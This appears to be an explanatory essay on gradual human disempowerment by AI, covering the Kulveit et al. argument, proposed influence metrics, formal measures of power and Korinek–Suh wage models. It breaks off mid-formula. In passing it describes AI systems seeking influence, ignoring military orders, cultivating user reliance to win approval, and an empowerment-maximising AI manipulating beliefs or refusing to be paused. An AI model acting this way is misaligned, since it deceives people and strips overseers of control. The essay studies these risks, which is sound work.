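# Displacement of humans by AI as a slow takeover, and how to measure it

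## What a slow takeover by displacement would be

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. It can happen without an AI system seizing power and without anyone intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues introduced the term in January 2025 and published the argument that July as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In this literature, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some comparably permanent loss. By October 2026 the general press had covered the idea, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

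A hypothetical maker of water pumps shows how the process would start. Its rivals let an AI system buy their steel and motors and get better prices, so the company does the same. For some months its purchasing staff check every order, then only the large ones, because checking has become the slowest step. The company next hands over hiring, because its rivals now fill posts in days, and finally investment decisions, such as which factory to expand and which product to drop. The directors still vote on each plan, but they cannot follow the reasoning behind it, and the one time they overrule the system, the share price falls. The detail about the share price comes from *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same process, in which replacing human managers comes to seem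 inevitable because refusing brings an immediate economic disadvantage.

At the pump maker, AI has done work that people did before, which is displacement, and the board has let an AI system make choices on its behalf, which is delegation. Neither amounts to disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate all the time and keep the means to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. Under its definition, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost practical influence and, for good, any realistic way to get it back. The pump maker's directors still have every legal power they started with, but they can't use those powers without damaging the company.

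### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning from firms to whole societies. 80,000 Hours breaks their argument into six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems roughly serve human interests today.
2. Several things keep them that way: voting, consumer demand, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on advanced AI will serve human interests less well.
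4. AI may outcompete people for key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly, and this would pull the systems further from human interests.
5. When one system drifts away from human interests, others become more likely to follow, as when rich companies sway a government.
6. People could therefore lose their influence bit by bit, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

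80,000 Hours bases the opening claim on humanity having grown more numerous, richer and longer-lived overall. The word "roughly" allows for exceptions such as wars and pollution.

The argument depends mostly on the idea that institutions serve people because they need them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, defended this idea in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that democracy spread because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built stronger armies and more productive economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. This is one reading of the history, and if moral argument or popular organisation also helped democracy spread, then part of what protects people would survive automation, and the decline would be shallower than the paper suggests.

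Duvenaud's other historical case is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and often knew the new entrepreneurs, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example shows that ownership and rank can outlast influence. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, and according to Duvenaud they ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms.

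### Explicit and implicit control

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep large systems serving their interests. Explicit control is deliberate steering, such as voting. Implicit control is the influence people have because a system depends on their work and cooperation, whether or not they are trying to steer it.

Consumer spending shows how closely the two are connected. Households influence what gets produced when they choose one product over another, and the paper counts this as explicit control. But households have money to spend because employers pay them. If wages shrink as a share of income, shoppers can still choose freely among the goods on offer, but their choices have less influence on what the economy produces.

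A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' labour also has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. *Position* says in its lay summary that a government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to make sure its citizens are represented. Soldiers are the starkest case, because a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs troops who will obey, and troops can refuse. If machines replace them, that check disappears without any change to the constitution or to who can vote.

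People can formally keep explicit control after they have lost implicit control. Duvenaud expects voters to keep electing politicians who promise to keep humans in charge, but he expects those politicians to find no workable way to slow automation because their countries are competing with others.

The distinction also explains why the authors do not think aligned AI would solve the problem. Aligned AI reliably pursues what the people it serves want, and tells them the truth. Every system at the pump maker could be aligned in this sense and do exactly what the company asks. The company would still have stopped needing its workers, and so would have lost much of its reason to care what they want.

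### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people live well, possibly much better than now, but have less control over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

Duvenaud describes how the milder condition could turn into the severe one. At first almost every good and service gets cheaper and better, and people may enjoy "luxury apartments" for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. After the economy has doubled enough times, some basic resource, perhaps land or energy, runs short again, and people have to compete with machines for it. By then, an acre that houses one family could support an enormous amount of computing. The rest of the economy gives up more each year by leaving that acre to the family, whose income no longer comes from work and may not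 keep pace.

Duvenaud calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story and grants that people might keep collecting a small rent forever. The case for absolute disempowerment therefore also has to assume that property rights and public transfers eventually fail. Relative disempowerment could happen without those failures, and rising incomes are not evidence against it.

### What pushes firms to adopt

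Kulveit and colleagues name four economic pressures to replace human workers with AI, the most direct of which is competition. A firm that keeps slower or more expensive human staff loses business to firms that automate, so a manager's opinion of automation hardly matters.

Companies also have an incentive to replace people with AI because it is easier to scale. An engineer needs years of education and then works limited hours, whereas a company with one AI system that can do the job can run as many copies as its hardware allows. Gaps in regulation add to this incentive. Employing a person brings payroll taxes, safety rules and liability that often have no counterpart for AI, and new rules tend to arrive after firms have reorganised.

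The remaining pressure is falling investment in human skills, driven by expectations. Companies that expect AI to do a job stop training people for it, and students stop choosing it. A few years later, there are fewer competent people to hire, so AI looks better by comparison than it would have if training had continued. Expecting AI to replace people therefore helps to bring that about, and the process can start before the AI is good enough to justify the expectation.

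### Why the losses would reinforce each other

The paper argues that even if people notice this happening, they may not be able to use the state or public opinion to protect their place in the economy, because the same pressures act on the state and on culture. Companies that profit from replacing workers have a motive to lobby for rules that allow it and to promote favourable attitudes towards it, and their growing wealth gives them the means. These rules and attitudes then lead to more automation, which gives the companies more wealth to spend on influence.

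The state adds another feedback loop. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has less reason to listen to them, and AI would also give it new power over what they read and believe, making organised resistance harder. Duvenaud thinks governments tolerate strikes and blocked roads partly because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing but free time, he thinks even a democratic government would feel forced to restrict protest.

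Culture shapes what people ask for. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make more addictive entertainment, which changes people's preferences and in time their politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect machine alternatives to spread into art and companionship, where people now depend on each other.

Each of these links is plausible, and lobbying by rich industries is familiar, but it is less certain that the links form a spiral. Influence can also run the other way, since a government that still answers to voters can tax AI profits, and a public that dislikes automated services can refuse to buy them. The paper says only that the distortions "may be mutually reinforcing". Much depends on timing, and Duvenaud wants better institutions in place before people lose their bargaining power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) goes further and faults gradual scenarios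 for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption.

### How this differs from a sudden takeover

The better-known fear is that AI systems will seek power for themselves. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread or work against the people who want to stop it. Carlsmith considers power-seeking the most salient route to catastrophe from unintended AI behaviour because, he argues, systems that do not seek power can do only as much harm as their existing power allows.

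In a displacement scenario, AI systems already have some power, and people keep giving them more, each time for a good reason in that particular case. There is no hostile system to catch and no single moment when people could act.

Other writers make similar distinctions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from "passive" loss, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast to supervise meaningfully. Researchers had focused mostly on the active kind. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold.

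In the future Duvenaud considers most likely, AI gradually displaces humanity to some extent, and then humanity either fails at alignment or suffers a much faster takeover. A society that had already handed over its factories and armies to AI would be poorly placed to resist such a takeover.

### Earlier versions of the idea

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning is good at goals people can measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crimes, but much less helpful with the goals behind them, such as preventing crime. In his scenario, the measurable goals displace the underlying ones as machine learning spreads. Police forces create a false sense of security, and investors own increasingly valuable shares while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an impact. People fix the measures for a while,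 but the fixes eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, and people leave those to machines too. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and offers it in place of the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

The second half of the post, the "bang", describes how training may produce AI systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain it. A war or cyberattack could then set off a cascade of failures. Humans could also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that it is ignored.

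Christiano explained in the comments below the post that it describes what happens if people fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues, in their later paper, expect trouble even if people succeed. Christiano also thought that the slow phase might look brief from outside, with perhaps about a year between things going wrong and an open takeover by machines.

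A closer precedent for the pump maker is the "production web", which Andrew Critch first described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story. Managers adopt software that recommends business decisions and find it can do nearly all of their job. Companies that insist on keeping human workers fall behind on price. The automated companies prefer to trade with one another because those deals close faster, until firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing form a loop that needs nothing from outside. Living standards rise at first. But the companies in the loop no longer have a commercial reason to look after people, and they eventually use up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen.

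Critch's 2021 post tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. The versions differ in details such as whether engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and whether banks automate or are bypassed. Competition drives the process whichever firm takes each step, so shutting down or realigning one company would not stop it. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a process driven by competition, and extend it to governments and culture.

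### A possible future, not yet a measured one

Critch and Russell call the production web a story. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a possible future. They argue from incentives and history, and report no measurement showing that people are losing influence in this way. There is no agreed probability either. Duvenaud puts the chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent, but this figure is not specific to the gradual route. 80,000 Hours is "very uncertain" how likely the gradual scenarios are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses a related possibility, that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they pass some threshold. It calls this highly speculative and notes that researchers lack empirical methods to detect or measure such effects. Kulveit and colleagues propose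 metrics for tracking human and AI influence in each system, but using them requires first deciding what counts as influence.

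## Choosing what to measure

Discussions of gradual disempowerment often fail to distinguish four quantities: AI use, displacement, delegation and loss of influence. AI use is how often people work with AI systems, and for what share of their tasks. Displacement means AI does work that people used to do, and delegation means people let AI make choices they used to make. Both happened at the pump maker. Loss of influence means people become less able to get the outcomes they want from an employer, a market or a government. The argument depends on loss of influence, which is by far the hardest of the four to measure.

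### A programmer whose AI writes all the code

A hypothetical programmer works at a company that sells appointment software to clinics. An AI system writes all her code. She talks to the clinics, decides which features the product should have, tries each new version and sends back whatever she doesn't like.

Her AI use is as high as it can be. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reports that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but hours of use don't measure who chose the work.

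Displacement is high too, because writing code used to fill most of her day, but it is harder to work out how high. If half of the new features are ones the company would never have paid anyone to build, the AI has added that work without replacing anyone. If the company would otherwise have hired two junior programmers, they have lost those jobs, and a record of her working day would not show it.

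She still picks the features, but she has delegated the choice of software libraries and database layout to the AI. The boundary is blurry, since the database layout affects which features will be easy to add next year. Researchers can use the time an AI system runs without a check as a rough measure of delegation, but it can mislead. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the tool work for longer without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. A researcher who looked only at run time would conclude that these users had stopped paying attention.

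A measure of influence has to specify whose influence it covers and over what. The programmer has lost no influence over the product and may have gained some, because she can now build things she never had time for. But she may well have lost some influence over her employer. If anyone who can talk to clinics could do her job, the company needs her less and has less reason to respond to a threat to resign. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the loss of this kind of implicit control.

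Now suppose the AI starts to propose features as well. Its proposals are usually good, so she accepts them, and after a year she can't explain why the product works the way it does. She delegates more than she did a year ago and has less influence over the product. If a survey asked her what share of her code AI writes, she would answer 100 per cent in both years.

People can also lose influence without using AI at all. For example, a landlord might let an AI system screen applicants. If the system rejects an applicant who then can't find anyone able to explain or reconsider the decision, that applicant has lost influence over where to live, even though AI has taken over none of their own work.

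### The indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues suggest indicators for the economy, culture and the state. Some adapt existing statistics such as the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. Others would need new data:

| Indicator | What it would show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI share of GDP, apart from labour and other capital | How much of the economy's output comes from AI | Who directs the AI, who receives the income, and the value of free services |
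| Fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes | How far boards and managers have handed over choices such as investment and hiring | Decisions that a person signs without reviewing, and AI's role in choosing the options |
| Unsupervised AI spending | How much money moves without a person approving each purchase | Whether a person set the budget and purpose, and can still stop the spending |
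| Share of widely consumed content that AI produces | How much of what people read, watch and hear comes from machines | Whether a person had the idea, and whether the content changes what anyone believes |
| Complexity of legislation | Whether citizens and legislators can still follow the laws that bind them | Complexity that predates AI, and help from AI in understanding the law |

The GDP and content indicators mostly track displacement, while those for corporate decisions and spending track delegation. The complexity of legislation is a closer measure of influence, because people struggle to contest a law they cannot understand, but it is still indirect. A useful indicator would have to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence, and Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to do this.

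Statisticians could estimate AI's share of GDP with a satellite account, a supplementary set of figures for an activity that cuts across the standard industry categories. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) gives the example of the marine economy, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis put at 1.8 per cent of GDP. The Peterson Institute for International Economics (PIIE, 2026) has a preliminary estimate for AI in the US of about $250 billion in 2025, a little under 1 per cent of GDP.

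That estimate treats AI as a sector, which doesn't quite measure what Kulveit and colleagues want to know. When a law firm's AI drafts contracts that its lawyers used to draft, a sector account would include the firm's payments for AI but still count its clients' fees as legal services. The choice of units matters as well. PIIE estimates that AI output, adjusted for quality, is growing by roughly 2,600 per cent a year, but this doesn't imply that people are losing influence at a similar rate. Brookings, a Washington research organisation, points out that companies offer many AI services free or add them to existing products without raising the price, so GDP leaves out some of the benefit.

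Counting corporate decisions raises a different problem, because the result depends on what counts as one decision. A board might set one annual strategy and leave ten thousand purchases to an AI system. AI would then make nearly all of the company's decisions by number, but if the strategy constrains the purchases, people would still make the decision that matters. Counting only "major" decisions is meant to deal with this, but companies would probably define "major" differently.

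### The objection to adoption figures

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, objects that many proposed metrics fail to distinguish empowering from disempowering uses of AI. It gives the example of a world where everyone uses AI to write all their code. People there need not be disempowered in any important sense, and many observers would welcome the extra work AI did for them.

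The same rise in AI adoption could accompany a gain in influence for one group and a loss for another, so even a perfect count of adoption would not show whether a given group had gained or lost influence. Actual counts are also far from perfect. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2026) notes that workers may not realise that their specialised software contains AI, and that the share of tasks done with AI varies dramatically among those who use it.

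The post suggests adding to adoption figures evidence that helps to interpret them, such as interviews with people who use AI in a particular job or sector. It also offers several signs of disempowerment that are more direct than adoption.

One sign of displacement is that people become less able to predict important features of a system's behaviour. The post compares an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an image generator and picks from the results, which is closer to curating. An interviewer could describe a change to the software and ask the programmer what would happen to the clinics' bookings. Prediction is a useful but incomplete test, because people can predict things they have no say in, as a prisoner may perfectly predict the guards' routine. A manager who hires an expert may also gain influence by taking advice she couldn't have predicted.

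Researchers could also ask people whether they feel disempowered. Self-reports are easy to collect and can reveal losses that outside observers didn't think to look for, but the answers may depend on when researchers ask. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study, looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions depart from reality or from that person's own values. Anthropic reports in its summary of the research that users tended to rate potentially disempowering conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on the results. A satisfaction score collected at the end of each conversation would have missed much of the regret.

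The post's remaining test is for rubber-stamping, in which people approve AI decisions without a check that would catch errors. An organisation can send reviewers cases they ought to flag and count how many they miss. Approval records can't replace this test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, but most of those requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't show whether users are checking them. A commenter on the post adds that oversight can fail even when the reviewer spots the problem, for instance because the organisation fears liability or responds too slowly. A separate test would have to establish whether spotting an error changes the outcome.

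### Power as the value of the available options

The post also suggests borrowing a formal definition of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed one to study why AI agents might seek power. They start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it as the average value attainable from a given state over many possible goals. In their notation:

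POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over goals of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the person's or agent's current state, and R is one possible goal, expressed as the reward each state brings. V*(s) is the total reward from taking the best course of action from s, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for already being in s. The factor at the front turns the total into an average per step.

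Suppose the programmer can choose one design for her software and cannot change it later. Nobody knows in advance what she will want, so each design gets a random value between 0 and 1. Her power is the average value of the best design available to her. With one design, that is 1/2. With two, she can take the better one, which raises the average to 2/3. With five, it is 5/6. In general, n designs give n/(n + 1), so each additional design adds less than the one before. Going from one design to five adds more than going from five to a hundred.

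The result depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal counted is staying at home, a housebound person has as much power as anyone. Turner and colleagues recognise this and give a partial answer. When one state offers everything another does and more, in a precise sense, they show that it has at least as much power under most ways of reassigning the goals' rewards among the states. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, still objects to assuming a spread of goals, because a real person has particular goals.

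Oberman studies an AI that can only give advice. For each goal, he asks how much the person could still guarantee no matter what the adviser says, given how often the person follows advice. The person's power falls if these guarantees decline for every goal. This avoids averaging over goals, but it can't rank some cases, such as a wealthy person who is housebound against a poor person who can travel. To get a single number, Oberman compares how well the person achieves their original goals now with how well they would have achieved them without the adviser.

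Oberman gives the example of a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions, stops because they are usually right, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. The driver still wants to reach the same places but has lost the habit of overruling the assistant. In Oberman's model, reliance grows with use, so a single test when the system is introduced may miss the danger. In one worked example, an adviser that maximises approval has an incentive to cultivate reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen.

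### Options that nobody can tell apart

Measuring people's power by the options they have can overstate it if they don't know what those options do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* imagines an AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. Suppose the remote has five buttons, each leading to a different outcome, with values drawn at random as before. The standard formula gives its owner a power of 5/6, because it assumes that she makes the best choice. But since she doesn't know what the buttons do, she has to press one at random, and gets 1/2 on average. Her average would be the same with one button or a million. If she learns what three of the buttons do and always presses the best of those three, her average rises to 3/4.

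Turner and colleagues address this in an appendix by replacing the best possible course of action with the best one the agent knows. They point out that some course of action would have a reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader therefore has the power to win. Under the corrected measure, people gain power when they learn how things work, even if they get no new options.

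*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) accounts for people's limited knowledge in its measure of power. It estimates how likely a person is to reach each possible goal, given that person's information, habits and reasoning ability. It then squares the probabilities, which rewards reliability, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone with four labelled buttons can reach any of four goals with certainty, so the sum is 4 and the person has 2 bits of power. Without labels, each goal has a probability of 1/4, the sum of the squares is also 1/4, and power drops to −2 bits. Sixteen unlabelled buttons would score −4 bits, so on this metric extra buttons reduce a person's power unless someone explains them. An AI that maximised the metric would have a reason to label its buttons and to commit itself to responding to them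 predictably.

A commenter on the forum post makes a similar point about music. Programming a sound wave directly can produce any possible sound, but a piano, which produces far fewer, is much more empowering because a person can use it to compose. Similarly, legislators with an AI system that can draft any bill gain little from the range of possible bills unless they can tell what each would do.

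These measures are safer to use for measurement than as goals for an AI, and the forum post also warns about using them as goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) examines a system that tries to increase human power and finds that it might strategically manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes refuse to let them pause it. The paper also leaves out people's ability to affect what others can achieve, which is a serious gap for measuring political influence because that influence consists largely of affecting other people.

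The calculations also need a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and nobody has a reliable one for a company, let alone a country. For now, the formal work is more useful for deciding what to ask: which outcomes people can still bring about, how reliably, and whether they know how.

### What to compare today's reading with

Even if researchers agreed on a measure and found that citizens had little influence over their government, they would not know whether AI was responsible. Kulveit and colleagues claim that societal systems roughly serve human interests today, but they do not mean that those systems are just. They also acknowledge that there are few external reference points for judging how well a whole society serves its members.

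Evidence that citizens are poorly represented long predates modern AI. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other scholars dispute how to interpret the result, but an index of citizens' influence that began in 2026 might well start low for reasons that predate modern AI. Skills can also decline for reasons other than AI. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, the share of US adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, too soon for chatbots to explain much of the change.

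Institutions that already respond poorly to people may be less able to correct a further loss, so a weak starting point doesn't refute the argument about gradual disempowerment. But it does make a single low reading poor evidence for that argument. Trends are better evidence. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends tracking how many of the people or systems whose agreement settles a decision are human, because individual changes may not look catastrophic. Trends also need a comparison, for example between agencies that adopted AI early and similar agencies that adopted it late. Otherwise, researchers could blame AI for a decline that was already under way, or overlook a loss because an unrelated reform was making institutions more responsive.

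Comparing people with what they could do unaided is difficult because unaided skill fades with disuse, a limitation Oberman lists for his measure. If researchers retest the driver's sense of direction every year, the gap between assisted and unaided performance can grow partly because the driver is getting worse without help, so dependence can look like a growing benefit from the assistant. If they keep the original level as the standard, they are comparing the driver with abilities the driver no longer has. Keeping both figures would at least make the lost skill visible.

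Researchers also have to decide whose influence matters, and over what. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a score from 0, for no meaningful agency, to 1, for strong human influence, and says that any such score involves value judgments. The score also doesn't show how influence is distributed among people, so a country's score could stay the same while a few executives gained the influence that millions of voters lost.

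### Early attempts at tracking

*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, is an early attempt to bring such measurements together. It is meant to cover AI's influence over important functions of society, and it pairs key indicators with a feed of news about AI in government, business and society. But AI's influence can grow without people losing any of theirs, as happened at first with the programmer. To detect disempowerment, the dashboard would also need to include measures of what people can still change.

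A news feed can provide early warning of developments that no official statistic covers, but it is a weak basis for measuring a trend. The number of stories depends on what editors find interesting as well as what happens, and a government's first AI system gets more coverage than its fiftieth. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup*, in which one of Kulveit's co-authors collects warning signs by hand, has the same limitation.

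The roundup also advises some suspicion of AI companies' reports on how people use their products, because the companies have an incentive to adjust the categories. One OpenAI report grouped "relationships and personal reflection" with "games and role-play", so readers could not tell from the total whether more people were confiding in the AI or more were playing games with it.

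## Modelling what people earn and own as AI does more of the work

Most people get their income from work, so the labour share is one of the more informative indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose. The only chart in their paper shows wages. Nottingham notes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the chart draws on a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise slightly and then collapse some time before machines can do everything.

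### Tasks and the automation frontier

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens to pay on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform every task humans can. The paper breaks all work down into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides, understanding a student's question and reading students' expressions.

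Each task has a complexity, i, which they suggest measuring by the amount of computation a machine needs to do it. This can be very different from how hard people find the task. Adding up a spreadsheet takes a machine almost no computation, while walking over rough ground takes a lot.

An index, I, marks the frontier of automation. Machines can do any task less complex than I, and people can do all of them:

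y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if i < I

y(i) = ℓ(i) if i ≥ I

Here y(i) is how much of task i gets done, k(i) is the capital (machines) working on it and ℓ(i) is the labour. The frontier rises exponentially, as computing power has. The tasks then combine into the economy's total output, Y:

Y = A [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1))

A stands for productivity, and Φ describes how tasks are spread over levels of complexity. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Korinek and Suh generally set it below 1, which means that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. For example, a hospital with unlimited scans but only one doctor to explain them can't treat many more patients.

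As long as labour is scarce, firms use machines for every task below the frontier and people for the rest. If Φ now stands for the share of tasks below the frontier, K for all capital and L for all labour, output becomes

Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1−Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

and the wage, which equals what one more worker would add, is

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) × [(1−Φ) × Y/L]^(1/σ)

If productivity and the number of workers are fixed, the wage depends only on output multiplied by the share of tasks that machines can't do. Automation raises output but reduces that share, so wages rise if output grows by a larger percentage than the share shrinks, and fall if it grows by a smaller one.

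### Why wages can collapse early

Suppose an economy has one unit of labour and ten of capital, with A = 1 and σ = 1/2. Output is then 1/[Φ²/10 + (1−Φ)²], and the wage is the square of (1−Φ)Y. As the frontier advances, this happens:

| Tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
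| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In this model, early automation is very good for workers. Capital is plentiful, so machines do their tasks cheaply, and people can concentrate on the tasks that limit output. Once about 70 per cent of tasks are automated, people crowd into the few that remain, and each extra person adds less and less to output.

Once machines can do 91 per cent of tasks (10/11), an extra worker is no more useful on the human-only tasks than on tasks machines can do, so workers earn what machines earn. The general threshold is Φ = K/(K+L), whatever the value of σ. In this example, 9 per cent of tasks still need a person when wages reach their lowest point, but there are more than enough people to do them. By then wages have fallen almost 80 per cent from their peak, while output has grown by half.

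Korinek and Suh show a sharper version with σ = 0.2, where tasks are even worse substitutes for each other. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent, so someone tracking only wages would have no warning of the fall. The labour share is an earlier warning sign, at least in the table, where it declines from the start while wages more than quadruple.

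### The race between automation and capital

The table holds capital at ten units, which is too pessimistic. Automation makes machines more profitable, so people build more of them, which makes the remaining human tasks scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

They work out what happens to wages in the long run if the human-only share of tasks shrinks by a constant percentage every year but never reaches zero. With the values they use in their simulations, if the share shrinks by less than 9 per cent a year, wages grow at twice the rate at which it shrinks, so faster automation is better for workers. Between 9 and 18 per cent, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18 per cent, wages collapse.

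In the middle range, wages grow more slowly than output, so the labour share must fall towards zero even as workers get richer. (The paper's formal statement gives the labour share a limit of one in this range, which conflicts with the paper's own growth rates.) This range also most resembles relative disempowerment.

The thresholds probably overstate how fast automation can go before wages fall. They are based on households saving 56 per cent of everything the economy produces, a very high rate by historical standards. If people saved less, capital would grow more slowly, and slower automation would be enough to bring wages down.

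### Whether human work has a limit

A lot depends on whether there is a most complex task that people can do. If there is, the frontier passes it at some point and no amount of saving helps, because wages fall to the level of a machine's earnings. The argument for such a limit is that the human brain has finite computing capacity. If complexity has no limit, some work always remains for people, and wages can rise forever provided that enough of it remains. Korinek and Suh simulate both possibilities, and a mixture:

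| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | What happens to wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | Unlimited; the human-only share shrinks by 1% a year | They grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Limited; machines can do everything after 20 years | They grow slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | Limited; machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
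| Bout of automation | A large share automated quickly, then an unlimited tail | They collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital catches up |

Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks, so the fact that new technology has kept creating jobs may not support the unlimited case as it seems to. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output is wanted, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again, all of which people did long before chatbots. If machines can do each of these tasks, they can do the new job as soon as it appears.

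Nottingham wanted to believe in the unlimited case, and hoped that people could use AI to take on ever more complex work. She changed her mind because high wages are themselves a reason to automate. In the model, the frontier moves at a pace that doesn't depend on wages. In reality, companies would try hardest to automate the tasks that had become most expensive, so the labour share could fall even if the complexity of human work had no limit.

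Korinek and Suh also test several additions to the model. Land and minerals make the outcome worse for workers, because the supply of both is fixed. If they take 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Automating research makes the outcome better, because it raises productivity, A, which sets the wage once workers and machines are interchangeable. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group with the rarest skills could earn more and more while everyone else's wage matched the cost of using a machine.

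Governments could keep wages growing by slowing automation or by reserving jobs such as judge and priest for people. In the simulation, society gives up little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

### How much growth would make up for a falling share

A simpler version of the model shows what workers would need from growth. It sets σ to 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case) and gives every task equal weight, so people split their spending equally across tasks, however cheap any of them gets. If capital does every automated task, the labour share equals the fraction of tasks that machines can't do.

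Say the economy produces 100 and people do 60 per cent of the tasks, so they earn 60. Machines then take over half of those tasks, and the labour share drops to 30 per cent. For the same workers to keep earning 60, output has to double to 200. They earn 45 if it only reaches 150, and 90 if it reaches 300.

Whether wages fall depends heavily on how fast the labour share falls. If the share halved in ten years, output would have to double in that time just to keep wages where they were. That requires growth of more than 7 per cent a year, whereas at 2 per cent a year output takes 35 years to double. Even if output did double in ten years, workers would be buying a much smaller part of what the economy produced, and the economy would depend less on them.

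The result depends on people spending the same on a task after it becomes cheap. In the earlier table, with σ at 1/2, people earned 65 per cent of all income from 30 per cent of the tasks, because spending had moved towards what machines couldn't do. Some economists think spending could also move towards goods that people want other people to make.

### Paying for the human touch

A robot might play a concert perfectly, and audiences might still pay to hear people. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, begins with a case in which a slight preference of this kind is enough to save the labour share. Suppose someone's satisfaction from machine-made goods, K, and human labour, L, is

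u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

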